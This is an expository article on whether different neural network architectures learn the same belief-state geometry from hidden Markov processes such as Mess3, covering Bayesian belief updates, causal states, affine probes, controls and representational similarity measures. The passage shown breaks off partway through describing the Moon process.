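# Do different neural network architectures learn the same belief-state geometry from hidden Markov processes?

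## What are belief states, and why might different networks come to share them?

A belief state is an observer's probability distribution over the possible internal states of a process. The observer cannot see these states directly, only the symbols the process emits, one at a time, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities after each symbol. If the process is simple enough, we can compute these distributions exactly and plot them as points, which form a definite and sometimes very intricate shape.

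Since 2024, researchers have looked for such figures inside neural networks. They define a small random process, train a network to predict sequences generated from it, and check whether the network's internal activity has the shape calculated from the process. The work began with transformers, the kind of network behind today's large language models, but the calculation doesn't depend on the network's architecture. If the figure comes from the data alone, networks with different architectures should learn the same one, and so should two networks with the same architecture that start from different random weights. This is a special case of the broader universality hypothesis, that networks that differ in such ways learn the same representations from the same data. It allows an unusually clean test because the experimenter knows the right answer in advance.

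### What each network keeps of the past

These networks are all trained to predict the next token. A token is one symbol of the sequence. For a language model it is a word or a piece of a word, and for the small processes in these experiments it is a letter or a digit. After each token, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next. The architectures differ mostly in how information about the context, meaning the tokens so far, reaches the current position.

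A transformer keeps the whole context, up to a fixed length. At each token position it has a vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. An operation called attention brings in information from earlier positions, but never from later ones. Because it can still access those earlier positions, a transformer doesn't have to compress the past into a summary.

A simple recurrent network stores information about earlier tokens only in one vector, its hidden state, so it cannot recover anything that vector has lost. At each step it multiplies the old hidden state by one matrix and the new token's vector by another, adds the two, and passes the sum through a squashing function such as the hyperbolic tangent.

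The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, carries two vectors from step to step, a cell state and a hidden state. It computes gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the cell state to erase, how much new content to add, and how much to pass on to the hidden state. The cell state changes mostly by scaling and addition, so it can retain information for many steps.

A gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler variant of the LSTM that has only a hidden state. One gate sets the mix of old state and new content, and another sets how much the old state contributes to the new content.

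A state-space model such as Mamba also carries a fixed-size state, but updates it linearly, with no squashing function in the recurrence. Mamba's update coefficients depend on the input, so different tokens can preserve or overwrite different parts of the state. Mamba stacks many of these layers, which add their outputs to a residual stream as a transformer's layers do.

### Updating a belief

The processes come from hidden Markov models, which have a finite set of latent states. At each step, the model emits a token and moves to a latent state, possibly the same one, with fixed probabilities. One matrix T^(x) for each token x describes the model completely. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that the model, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j.

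Write the observer's belief as a row vector η, with one probability for each latent state. The product ηT^(x) then holds, for each latent state, the probability that the model emits x and ends up there. Adding up its entries, which is the same as multiplying by a column of ones, **1**, gives the total probability of x. Dividing by that total gives the new belief:

η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)**1**)

The denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. It is also the probability that an ideal observer would have given to x just before seeing it. An observer who has seen nothing yet starts from the stationary distribution, the long-run share of time that the model spends in each latent state.

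The standard test case is a process called Mess3, which has three latent states and three tokens, a, b and c. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used it for the experiment that started this line of research. Mess3 has two numerical parameters, usually α = 0.85 and x = 0.05. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) gives its transition matrices. At each step, the process stays in its latent state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new latent state with probability 0.85, and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075. The first row of T^(a), the matrix for token a, is therefore (0.765, 0.00375, 0.00375). The first entry is 0.9 × 0.85, the probability of staying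 in the first state and emitting a, and each of the others is 0.05 × 0.075, the probability of moving to that state and emitting a.

The belief η starts at the stationary distribution, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Suppose the first token is a. The columns of T^(a) add up to 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075, so ηT^(a) is a third of each. Its entries add up to 1/3, the probability of a, because nothing distinguishes the tokens yet. Dividing by that total gives the new belief, (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the second token is b, multiplying this belief by T^(b) gives about (0.0579, 0.0967, 0.0085). These entries add up to 0.163, the probability of b at this point, and dividing by that total gives the next belief, (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

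The observer now considers the second latent state most likely, but the a still affects its belief. The order of the tokens matters, since ba would give (0.593, 0.355, 0.052) instead. The sequence aa would give about (0.975, 0.013, 0.013). If c follows ab, the belief becomes (0.178, 0.280, 0.542), which still reflects all three tokens, the oldest most weakly.

Three probabilities that sum to one have two degrees of freedom, so each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one latent state. The token a moves the belief from certainty in the first latent state to (0.990, 0.005, 0.005), from certainty in the second to (0.374, 0.593, 0.033), and from certainty in the third to (0.374, 0.033, 0.593). The update maps straight lines to straight lines, so the token a moves every belief in the full triangle into the smaller triangle with these three corners. The tokens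 b and c do the same towards the other two corners of the full triangle. After any token, the belief therefore lies in one of three smaller triangles, which overlap a little but leave a gap in the middle. The starting point (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is in that gap, so no context leads back to it.

The same three maps apply again at the next token. Each small triangle now contains three smaller ones, with shrunken copies of the gap, and after ten tokens there are 3^10, or 59,049, pieces, one for each possible context. The pieces keep shrinking because every latent state can follow every other and emit any token, so earlier tokens gradually have less effect on the belief state. In the limit, the pieces form a fractal, a figure whose pattern repeats at ever smaller scales. The fractal has infinitely many points, although the machine that generates the data has only three latent states, so predicting a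 process can take far more structure than generating it.

### Different beliefs, same next token

In Mess3, the probability that the next token is *a* equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in the first latent state, and likewise for *b* and *c*. The next-token probabilities therefore form the same fractal as the beliefs, shrunk by about a third. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for Mess3, linear maps convert beliefs to next-token probabilities and back, so no linear test can distinguish which of the two a network represents. In general, only the map from beliefs to next-token probabilities is guaranteed to exist, because several beliefs may give the same probabilities. This is called next-token degeneracy.

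A simple example is the Zero-One-Random process, which emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three latent states, one for each position in this cycle. An observer who joins at an unknown moment assigns each state a probability of 1/3. After the context 10, either the 1 was random and the 0 was fixed, or the 1 was fixed and the 0 was random, with equal probability. After the context 01, both symbols must have been fixed, so the observer knows that the random bit comes next. Each belief in the table gives the probabilities that the process is about to emit its fixed 0, its fixed 1 or its random bit.

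| Context | Belief | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance of another 0 after that 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 10 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 0 |
| 01 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1 |

In all three contexts, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Once that token is seen, the correct predictions for the following one are completely different. If a 0 comes after 10, it must be the fixed 0, so the next token is certain to be 1. If a 0 comes after 01, it must be the random bit, so the next token is certain to be 0. A predictor that kept only its next-token probabilities would lose the information it needs to make these later predictions.

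With two tokens, the next-token prediction is a single number, and it equals 1/2 for every belief on the line from the "random" corner of the triangle to the middle of the opposite side. All three beliefs in the table lie on that line, so next-token probabilities cannot distinguish them. Processes with this degeneracy are therefore a sharper test. If a network trained only on the next token still represents such beliefs differently, then next-token probabilities alone cannot explain the geometry of its internal representations.

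Zero-One-Random also shows that beliefs need not form a fractal. It has only seven belief states, because after at most three tokens the observer knows exactly which state the process is in, and from then on the belief moves from corner to corner.

### Causal states

The beliefs described so far depend on knowing the generator. We can also sort contexts using only the process, meaning the probabilities of all token sequences. This approach comes from computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of the physics of chaotic systems. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, define a causal state as a class of all pasts that imply the same probabilities for the entire future.

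These classes can be built in stages. The first stage groups pasts that give the same probabilities for the next token. The second splits any group whose members give different probabilities for the next two tokens, the third does the same for the next three, and so on indefinitely. In Zero-One-Random, the contexts 10 and 01 are in the same group at the first stage and in different groups at the second. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the finished classes predict as well as the full past, and that no other grouping that predicts this well needs less memory. Any grouping that predicts as well with the same amount of memory is identical to these classes, except on pasts with probability zero.

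Strictly, causal states are defined over infinitely long pasts. After a short context, the observer is often still in a transient state, on the way to a permanent one. In Zero-One-Random, four of the seven beliefs are transient, and the other three, at the corners of the triangle, are the causal states in the strict sense. In Mess3, no token ever reveals the hidden state with certainty, and there are infinitely many permanent causal states.

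Two contexts that lead to the same belief state imply the same probabilities for future observations, so they always belong to the same causal state. If the generator has no redundant parts, contexts in the same causal state also lead to the same belief state.

Belief states have more structure than causal states, which are only classes, with no positions or distances between them. A belief state is a point, and if it lies halfway between two others, the probability it gives to any future is halfway between theirs. Two networks could therefore distinguish exactly the same causal states without sharing a belief geometry, because they could arrange those states in their activations in unrelated ways.

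### Many generators, one geometry

An obvious objection is that the network has no access to the generator, and infinitely many generators produce the same process. It is unclear why the network should represent the belief states of the particular generator the experimenter wrote down.

The "one" state of Zero-One-Random can be split into two copies that behave identically, with a coin toss to choose between them. The token probabilities stay the same, but there are now four latent states, so the beliefs lie in a tetrahedron instead of a triangle. A belief can move in the direction from one copy to the other without changing any prediction. Riechers and Elliott (2025), in *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models of classical stochastic processes*, call such directions inert. A difference δ between two beliefs is inert if δT^(w)**1** = 0 for every string of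 tokens w, where T^(w) is the product of the matrices for the tokens in w. Collapsing every inert direction and dropping any dimension that no context reaches gives a minimal generator.

The dimension of the minimal generator depends only on the process. It equals the number of linearly independent rows in a table with contexts down the side and possible continuations along the top, where each cell holds the probability of that continuation after that context. Riechers and Elliott use a finite piece of this table to build a standard version of the minimal generator, following theorems from Daniel Upper's 1997 doctoral thesis. Two models generate the same process if and only if they lead to the same standard version.

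The belief geometry of the minimal generator is unique up to a linear map, as Riechers and colleagues state without spelling out a proof. The reason can be seen by comparing two minimal generators of the same process. After any given context, their beliefs must give the same probability to every future. In both generators those probabilities are linear functions of the belief, and they determine the belief because a minimal generator has no redundant dimensions. Beliefs in one generator can therefore be mapped linearly to future probabilities, and from those to beliefs in the other, using the same map for every context.

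A match "up to a linear map" preserves straight lines and midpoints, but not necessarily distances or angles. The map can rotate the Mess3 triangle or stretch it into a sliver.

The minimal generator may also not be a hidden Markov model. Collapsing directions can leave matrices with negative entries, and the smallest linear description of a process may have no interpretation in terms of latent states and their probabilities. A generalized hidden Markov model keeps the same formulas without requiring that interpretation. It consists of a starting row vector with real entries, a real matrix for each token, and a column vector that replaces **1** and is left unchanged by the sum of the matrices. The only other requirements are that the starting vector times this column vector equals one and that no sequence of tokens has a negative probability. The update rule is the same as before. The vectors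 it produces need not be probabilities of anything, although the literature often still calls them belief states, and each one still determines the probability of every possible future.

Riechers and colleagues test two processes that need this freedom. A single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, can generate the first, called the Bloch Walk, but no finite hidden Markov model can. The Bloch Walk's belief vectors form a pattern in a disc rather than a triangle. The second, the Moon process, comes from earlier work by Fanizza and colleagues. No finite hidden Markov model or finite quantum model can generate it, but a three-dimensional generalized hidden Markov model can. Normalisation removes one dimension, as *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) notes, so the belief vectors of a three-dimensional model can be plotted in two dimensions.

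### The prediction

The network does not need to guess which generator the experimenter had in mind, because all generators of a process share the minimal geometry, which is a property of the data. Shai and colleagues (2024) gave this as the reason they could find belief geometry in a transformer, and so they expected to find the same geometry in other architectures, including Mamba. In an earlier blog post with the same title as the paper (2024), Shai and four collaborators wrote more broadly that the framework applies to "any optimal predictor, not just transformers".

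The 2024 paper predicted that the result would not depend strongly on the architecture, so long as the network has a residual stream and learns by predicting future tokens. The first condition is odd, because the same passage cites recurrent networks as support, and a plain recurrent network has no residual stream. The prediction is probably best read without it. The theory specifies which geometry to look for in any network, but it doesn't establish that a network must represent that geometry to predict well. This is less clear for a transformer than for a recurrent network, where information about the past can reach the present only through the network's state.

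The theory predicts that networks will share the same geometry only up to an affine map (a linear map followed by a shift). The transformer in the 2024 experiments had 64 numbers in its residual stream at each position, and the Mess3 figure takes up two dimensions. The figure could lie in any flat slice of that space, stretched in any way and away from the origin. Two transformers that differ only in their random starting weights are unlikely to use the same slice, so comparing them number by number would show a mismatch even if the prediction were true. Researchers therefore use regression to look for an affine map from each network's activations to the true beliefs. The other 62 dimensions can differ, so two networks that match in this sense may have little else in common.

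A network with several layers produces a different vector after each one, and an LSTM has both a hidden state and a cell state. The last layer only has to supply next-token probabilities, so in a process with next-token degeneracy, distinctions that matter for later tokens could already be lost there. Searching only that layer could therefore miss belief-state geometry elsewhere in the network.

Finally, the theory describes optimal predictors, and no trained network is quite optimal. An LSTM that predicts Mess3 badly and lacks the fractal is not a counterexample to universality. Comparing two architectures therefore requires first knowing how well each predicts.

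## How can one tell whether two networks hold the same belief geometry?

Most experiments in this field use a regression called an affine probe to compare each network with the beliefs calculated from the process. They don't compare the networks with each other. If both match the calculated beliefs, the experimenters conclude that the networks share a geometry.

### The affine probe

Riechers and colleagues give the fullest procedure. They list every context of one to eight tokens that the process can produce, because their networks read at most eight. Mess3, for example, can produce any string of its three tokens, so it has 3 + 9 + 27 + … + 6,561 = 9,840 contexts. They run each context through the trained network and record the activations at the last token. Concatenating the activations from four layers of width 64 gives 256 numbers per context. Bayes' rule gives the true belief η for the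 same context.

The regression then looks for a matrix L and a shift b such that, for every context w with activations a_w,

η_w ≈ a_w L + b

The same L and b apply to every context. The fit minimises the squared distance between the two sides, averaged over contexts weighted by their probabilities. Fitting the shift b adds an input that always equals 1, so the regression has 257 inputs.

Activations barely vary in some directions, and a fit that relies on those directions mostly amplifies noise. The procedure therefore drops every direction whose singular value, which measures how much the activations vary along it, is below a fraction r of the largest. To choose r, Riechers and colleagues split the contexts into ten parts, fit on nine, measure the error on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. They test about fifty values of r this way, keep the one with the lowest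 average error, refit on all the contexts, and report the root mean square error (RMSE) of that final fit. Other experiments use R², the share of the beliefs' variance that the fit explains, which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for always guessing the average belief.

There are 38 contexts for every input, but the weighting makes overfitting easier than this ratio suggests. Each context length gets an eighth of the total weight, so the 120 contexts of four tokens or fewer carry half of it. A regression with 257 inputs can usually fit 120 points exactly, whatever the targets are. The risk of overfitting is greater for FRDN, another process in the same experiments, because it emits only two different tokens and so has at most 510 contexts.

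The number of distinct belief states matters even more. The RRXOR process emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they agree. It has just 36 belief states. If a network assigned each of them an arbitrary point in a 64-dimensional space, an affine map could send almost any such set of points exactly onto any 36 targets. The probe would fit perfectly even if the network had only learned to tell the belief states apart and their arrangement meant nothing. Balcells and colleagues found a mild form of this problem. When they decoded the belief that follows from the last token alone, which takes only two or three values, R² was nearly 1 even for activations from sequences of independent random tokens. Mess3 is a harder test because a single map has to fit thousands of different beliefs.

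### What a match leaves open

An affine map preserves straight lines and mixtures but not lengths or angles, so a good fit doesn't determine the figure's position, size or angles in the activations. It also doesn't measure how much of the activations' variance the figure accounts for. If the beliefs take up two of a network's 64 dimensions, with a variance of 0.01 in each, and the other 62 dimensions have a variance of 1, the figure accounts for only 0.03% of the variance, but the probe can still recover it perfectly. The largest singular-value cutoff r that Riechers and colleagues consider is one thousandth of the largest singular value. Variance is proportional to the square of the singular value, so their probe can always use directions with about a millionth of the variance of the largest. Measuring the figure's share requires a regression from beliefs to activations, which shows how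 much of the activations' variance the beliefs explain. Balcells and colleagues fitted this reverse map, but they used it to alter the activations of language models and observe the effect on predictions.

Two networks can encode the same beliefs even when a regression from one to the other explains little of the variance. For example, let u and v be the two coordinates of a belief in the Mess3 triangle. Network A has three activations, (u, v, r), where r records whether the first token was an *a*. Network B has (u, v, s), where s records whether the number of tokens is even. Suppose that the four quantities are uncorrelated and scaled to a variance of 1. An affine probe recovers the beliefs perfectly from either network, but a regression from A to B explains only two thirds of B's variance because A's activations contain no linear information about s. If s has a variance of 98 instead of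 1, the regression explains only 2%, although both probes are still perfect.

If both probes have low error, their decoded figures match closely. RMSE obeys the triangle inequality, so if A's decoded beliefs have an error of 0.02 and B's have an error of 0.03, the two figures differ by at most 0.05. The probes give no information about r and s.

### Controls

A low error could also come from the regression or the data rather than from anything the network has learned. Researchers use several controls to check for this, some much stronger than others.

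Shuffling is the weakest control. Shai and colleagues randomly reassigned the Mess3 beliefs to contexts a thousand times, and the regression mapped every context to about the centre of the triangle. A regression on 64 numbers therefore can't produce a fractal from arbitrary data. But shuffling destroys every link between context and belief, including the trivial one that a context ending in *a* usually makes the first latent state likely. A network that retained only the last token would easily fit the true beliefs better than the shuffled ones. For RRXOR, a better version would permute the 36 belief states among themselves, so that contexts with the same belief still shared a target. A network that represented these states as 36 arbitrary points would fit equally well before and after the permutation, which would reveal that their arrangement was arbitrary.

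Held-out contexts help detect overfitting. Shai and colleagues fitted the map on 20% of the contexts and found a similar error on the other 80%. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, measured the probe's error for 16 Mess3 transformers on 1,024 sequences not used to fit it. In Mess3, however, such tests mostly check whether the map can interpolate, because a held-out context nearly always has a close neighbour among the contexts used for fitting. For example, the belief in the first latent state is 0.984 after *baaa* and 0.989 after *aaaa*.

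Untrained networks are a stricter control. A network with random weights still mixes recent tokens into its activations, and a regression can often recover those tokens. Riechers and colleagues found much higher error for untrained networks than for trained ones. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, got a different result with small transformers trained on processes with four latent states and six tokens. In the version where the tokens revealed most about the latent state, a probe decoded the beliefs with an R² of 0.925 on held-out sequences. However, the average divergence between decoded and true beliefs was 0.029 for trained networks and 0.032 for untrained ones, which is not a reliable difference, and a probe given only the last four tokens reached 0.027. In a version with less revealing tokens, the divergence was 0.025 for both trained and untrained networks, and 0.011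 for the four-token probe. Training stopped as soon as the loss came within 0.02 nats per token of the best possible, so these networks may have had more to learn. Even so, a high R² without an untrained baseline is weak evidence that training produced the geometry.

Riechers and colleagues also tested how well the activations fitted a Markov approximation of order three, which predicts from only the last three tokens. Its latent states are the possible blocks of three tokens, 27 for Mess3 and 64 for the Bloch Walk, which has four tokens. The researchers chose order three because 64 states match the width of their layers. The activations fitted this approximation much worse than they fitted the true beliefs, which the researchers took as evidence against a short-memory explanation.

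I don't think the Markov belief is a fair rival, because it has too many dimensions. After three tokens, it is at one of 27 corners, and a linear map needs 26 dimensions to reach them all independently. Suppose a network remembers only the last three Mess3 tokens, perfectly, but stores each one separately, which takes six dimensions. If all three-token blocks are equally likely, a regression from those six dimensions explains only 6/26, or 23%, of the variance of the Markov target, so the network would fail the test for three-token memory despite having one. It is fairer to test how well the recent tokens predict the true beliefs, as X did. One could also compute the belief from the last few tokens only, as Balcells and colleagues did in one of their tests, so that the rival lies in the same triangle as the true belief.

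Riechers and colleagues also compare angles by calculating the cosine similarity between every pair of true beliefs and between every pair of decoded beliefs. The two sets of similarities agree with an R² of 0.99 or more. This adds little to a low regression error, because if every decoded point is close to its target, the angles between decoded points must be close to the angles between targets. In Mess3, a belief vector is at least 0.577 long, so an error of 0.02 can turn it by at most two degrees. The cosines are also calculated after the affine map has fitted the decoded points to the true beliefs, so they can't show that the network itself preserves any angles.

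### Beliefs or next-token probabilities?

None of these controls rules out that a network represents only its prediction for the next token. In Mess3, as noted earlier, a linear probe cannot tell such predictions from beliefs, and the row sums of T^(a) show why. From the first latent state, the probability of emitting *a* is 0.765 + 0.00375 + 0.00375 = 0.7725. From either of the other two it is 0.0425 + 0.0675 + 0.00375 = 0.11375. Weighting these by the belief gives

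P(a) = 0.7725η₁ + 0.11375(η₂ + η₃) = 0.11375 + 0.65875η₁

because η₂ + η₃ = 1 − η₁. The other two tokens work the same way, each with its own latent state. Subtracting 0.11375 and dividing by 0.65875 turns the probabilities back into beliefs, so a probe that received only the three probabilities would score perfectly.

The Bloch Walk and Moon processes have the same problem as Mess3. In the Bloch Walk, the published matrices give each token a probability of 0.25 plus or minus 0.069 times one of the two belief coordinates, so an affine map recovers the belief from the probabilities. An affine map also works for the Moon process, because its three token probabilities are linearly independent functions of a three-dimensional belief vector. Of the four processes that Riechers and colleagues use, only FRDN has next-token degeneracy, which lets a linear probe separate the two explanations.

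If a network predicts well, a linear probe can read the logarithms of the next-token probabilities from its last layer, up to a constant shared by all tokens. This is because an affine map turns the last layer's output, which a transformer normalises first, into one number per token, called a logit. The predicted probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits.

For Mess3, one can estimate each belief coordinate from the network's output as 1/3 plus 0.522 times the difference between the corresponding token's log-probability and the average log-probability of all three tokens. The estimate is exact at the corners and centre of the belief triangle, but it moves the midpoint of an edge from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0.57, 0.57, −0.14), so the sides bulge outwards. A network whose last layer contained only its output would therefore still show a slightly swollen copy of the fractal.

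The appropriate control is to test whether the true beliefs can be decoded more accurately from the network's activations than from either the true next-token probabilities or their logarithms. Balcells and colleagues did this for language models that saw the processes only in their prompts. For two families of processes with next-token degeneracy, the activations gave better results than both alternatives. For a third, they gave better results than the logarithms, but better results than the probabilities in only about half of the versions tested. In Mess3 they had no advantage over the probabilities, which follows from the algebra. Shai and colleagues did something similar for RRXOR, comparing distances between pairs of decoded beliefs with distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) and between the next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). Riechers and colleagues report no such control.

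### Comparing networks directly

One can also compare two networks' activations on the same contexts directly, without using the calculated beliefs. The measures for this differ mainly in which changes to the activations leave the score unaffected. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) sets out these differences for the most common measures.

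Regression predicts one network's activations from the other's. The result depends on the direction, so it makes sense to run it both ways. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the pair of directions, one in each network, that correlate best, then the next best pair, and so on, and averages the correlations. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether the same contexts are similar in both networks. It takes the dot products between all pairs of contexts in each network, after centring, and compares the two tables. Procrustes distance rotates and reflects one set of points to bring it as close as possible to the other and measures the remaining difference.

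The table shows these measures for networks A and B above. The Procrustes result is given as a cosine, so 1 means identical. In the last column, B is a copy of A with u stretched tenfold.

| Measure | Changes it ignores | r and s differ, equal variance | r and s differ, s has variance 98 | B is A with u stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine probe, each network to beliefs | any affine map that keeps u and v readable | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
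| Regression, A to B | any invertible affine map of A | 0.67 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Regression, B to A | any invertible affine map of B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| CCA, average correlation | any invertible affine map of either | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | shifts, rotations, reflections, overall scale | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Procrustes, as a cosine | shifts, rotations, reflections, overall scale | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.69 |

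The theory predicts agreement only up to an affine map, so the last column should count as a full match. CKA and Procrustes distance penalise the affine difference, but CCA ignores it. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) recommends CCA for this reason, because a network usually applies an affine map to a layer's output before using it. But CCA gives every direction the same weight. If two networks of width 64 shared the two belief dimensions exactly and nothing else, their average correlation would be 2/64, or 0.03. SVCCA, a common variant, discards the directions with the least variance before applying CCA, so it could lose the belief geometry if that geometry accounts for little of the variance.

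Kornblith and colleagues argue that a good measure should not be invariant to all affine maps. Training is sensitive to the scale of different directions, and networks with different random starting weights tend to develop similar high-variance directions. A measure unaffected by scale can't distinguish networks that agree in these directions from networks that agree only in low-variance ones. CKA can, because it is very close to CCA with each direction weighted by its variance, as *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) shows. Kornblith and colleagues also prove that when a network has at least as many dimensions as there are data points, any measure invariant to invertible linear maps generally gives the same score whatever the activations are. This applies to RRXOR, which has 36 points in 64 dimensions.

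I would take their argument as a reason to report both whether the belief geometry is present, using the affine probe, and how much of the network's representation it makes up, using CKA or the reverse regression.

Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, add the requirement that a measure for comparing many networks be a proper distance. It must obey the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both close to a third must be fairly close to each other. The usual scores based on CCA and CKA can violate this, but Procrustes distance and the arccosine of the average canonical correlation obey it. The belief figure can take the place of the third network only if each network's activations as a whole are close to the figure, with little else in them. Two matches with the figure would then imply a match between the networks. *What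 Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that a small Procrustes distance limits how much linear decoders trained on the two networks can differ on average, whereas an affine probe tests a single target.

Direct measures have statistical problems of their own. CKA depends on the ratio of dimensions to data points and can indicate similarity that isn't there, according to the review of earlier work in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026). *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) cites evidence that CKA can overreact to outliers and to fairly small changes. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that regressions with many inputs inflate agreement, as does picking the best of many layer pairs, and even two four-layer networks have 16 pairs.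 Both warnings also apply to affine probes, because researchers often report the best layer or concatenate all the layers.

Even a sound direct measure can be hard to interpret. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent networks on three tasks with SVCCA and CKA, and the networks clustered by architecture under both measures. A and B would also differ under these measures even though they hold exactly the same beliefs, so the clustering doesn't by itself rule out universality.

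## Do transformers and recurrent networks trained on the same process hold the same geometry?

Shai and colleagues started this line of research with one small transformer, which had four layers, a residual stream of width 64 and a context of ten tokens. They trained it on Mess3 for a million epochs, with fresh sequences in every batch. Then they ran every possible input through it and fitted an affine map from the residual stream activations after the last layer to the true beliefs. The fitted points reproduced the Mess3 fractal with a mean squared error of 0.0004, or 0.0003 when they used the activations after the final normalisation step.

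Always guessing the centre of the triangle would give a mean squared error of about 0.30 over the nine two-token contexts, or 0.10 if also averaged over the three coordinates. The transformer's error is less than half a percent of either number.

The shuffled and held-out controls described earlier make it unlikely that the fractal is an artifact of the regression. Shai and colleagues also repeated the regression on copies of the network saved during training. The fractal sharpened gradually, and the regression error fell along with the prediction loss.

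All of this concerns a single architecture. Shai and colleagues predicted that other architectures would learn the same geometry, but the only support they could cite was a hackathon project.

### The first recurrent networks

That project was Keenan Pepper's *RNNs represent belief state geometry in their hidden states*, from June 2024. According to Shai and colleagues, Pepper showed that recurrent networks represent the belief geometry of Mess3 and RRXOR, the processes that Shai and colleagues used in their own experiments. Simplex, where Shai and Riechers work, co-hosted the hackathon with Apart and PIBBSS and lists the project among the winners. Neither account gives the size of the networks, the number of runs or the error of the fit, so Pepper's result is encouraging but can't be compared numerically with the transformer's 0.0004.

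Neuroscientists had already found a similar result in recurrent networks trained on a decision task designed for mice, in which the right choice depends on two latent variables that change at very different speeds. In *Reverse-engineering recurrent neural network solutions to a hierarchical inference task for mice*, the networks behaved much like an ideal Bayesian observer and represented beliefs about both variables in a two-dimensional subspace. But the task was to make decisions rather than predict the next token, and the study did not include a transformer for comparison.

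### Sixteen networks

In the main comparison, from 2025, Riechers and colleagues trained a transformer, an LSTM, a GRU and a plain recurrent network on each of four processes: Mess3, the Bloch Walk, FRDN and Moon. All sixteen networks have four layers of width 64 and read eight tokens at a time. Training lasted 20,000 epochs, without regularisation such as dropout or weight decay. A standard epoch had 200 batches of 128 sequences, or 512 million sequences over a whole run.

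Riechers and colleagues kept the depth the same so that differences between the networks would reflect their architectures and not their capacities, but matching depth does not fully equalize capacity. The stated sizes imply about 30,000 trainable parameters for the plain recurrent network, 88,000 for the GRU, 118,000 for the LSTM and 200,000 for the transformer. If anything, this makes agreement between them more impressive, because the smallest network has only about a seventh as many parameters as the largest.

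The setup also differs from the 2024 experiment. The transformer has four attention heads per layer instead of one, the optimiser is Adam instead of plain gradient descent, and the probe uses all four layers at once instead of only the last.

### Three processes with no finite hidden Markov generator

No finite hidden Markov model can generate the Bloch Walk, FRDN or Moon process. The reason differs somewhat for each, and their published matrices are simple enough to show it.

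**The Bloch Walk** has four tokens, 0 to 3, and a single qubit can generate it. Physicists describe the state of a qubit as a point in a ball, and for this process only a flat disc through the middle of the ball matters. The centre of the disc, where the observer starts, stands for complete ignorance, and the rim for as much certainty as a qubit allows. Tokens 0 and 1 push the belief up and down, and tokens 2 and 3 push it right and left. If z is the height and x the sideways position, a 0 changes them to

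z′ = (z + v) / (1 + vz) and x′ = −0.96x / (1 + vz), with v = 0.275

Starting from the centre, three 0s in a row raise the belief to heights of 0.275, 0.511 and then 0.689. Repeated 0s move it closer to the rim but never across it. Each 0 also flips the belief from left to right or back. A 1 immediately after a 0 exactly undoes the 0's effect, and 2 and 3 cancel each other in the same way.

No finite hidden Markov model can generate this process. The beliefs of such a model would be mixtures of finitely many certainties, one for each hidden state, so in the plane of the disc they would fill a polygon. Long contexts bring the belief arbitrarily close to infinitely many points on the rim. A polygon containing all of those points would have to extend past the circle near some of them, where the rules give some continuation a negative probability.

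The data are ordinary strings of digits with nothing quantum about them, and a network needs only two ordinary numbers, x and z, to track the belief. Tracking it reduces the loss very little, though. Even at the rim, the most likely token has a probability of only 0.319, and an optimal predictor's loss is at most 0.02 nats per token below the 1.39 nats that come from giving all four tokens equal probability.

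**FRDN** has two tokens, a and b, and needs a qutrit, the three-level version of a qubit. Every a resets the belief to the same point, so all that matters is the number of b's since the last a. With the parameters that Riechers and colleagues used, the chance that the next token is a goes like this:

| Number of b's since the last a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
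| Chance that the next token is a | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

The numbers jump around because each b rotates part of the belief vector by 2,000 radians, or about 112 degrees after removing full turns. No number of these steps adds up to a whole number of turns, so the pattern never repeats, however long the run of b's. A finite hidden Markov model can't produce this pattern because, during a long run of one token, its predictions always settle to a constant or to a cycle with a whole number of steps.

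The table also illustrates FRDN's next-token degeneracy. The chance of an a is almost the same after two b's as after five, but if another b comes, it drops to 0.08 in one case and 0.29 in the other.

**Moon** has three tokens, and here even a finite quantum system is not enough, as Fanizza and colleagues proved. Again every a resets the belief. After that, what counts is the quantity

t = (number of b's) − 0.693 × (number of c's)

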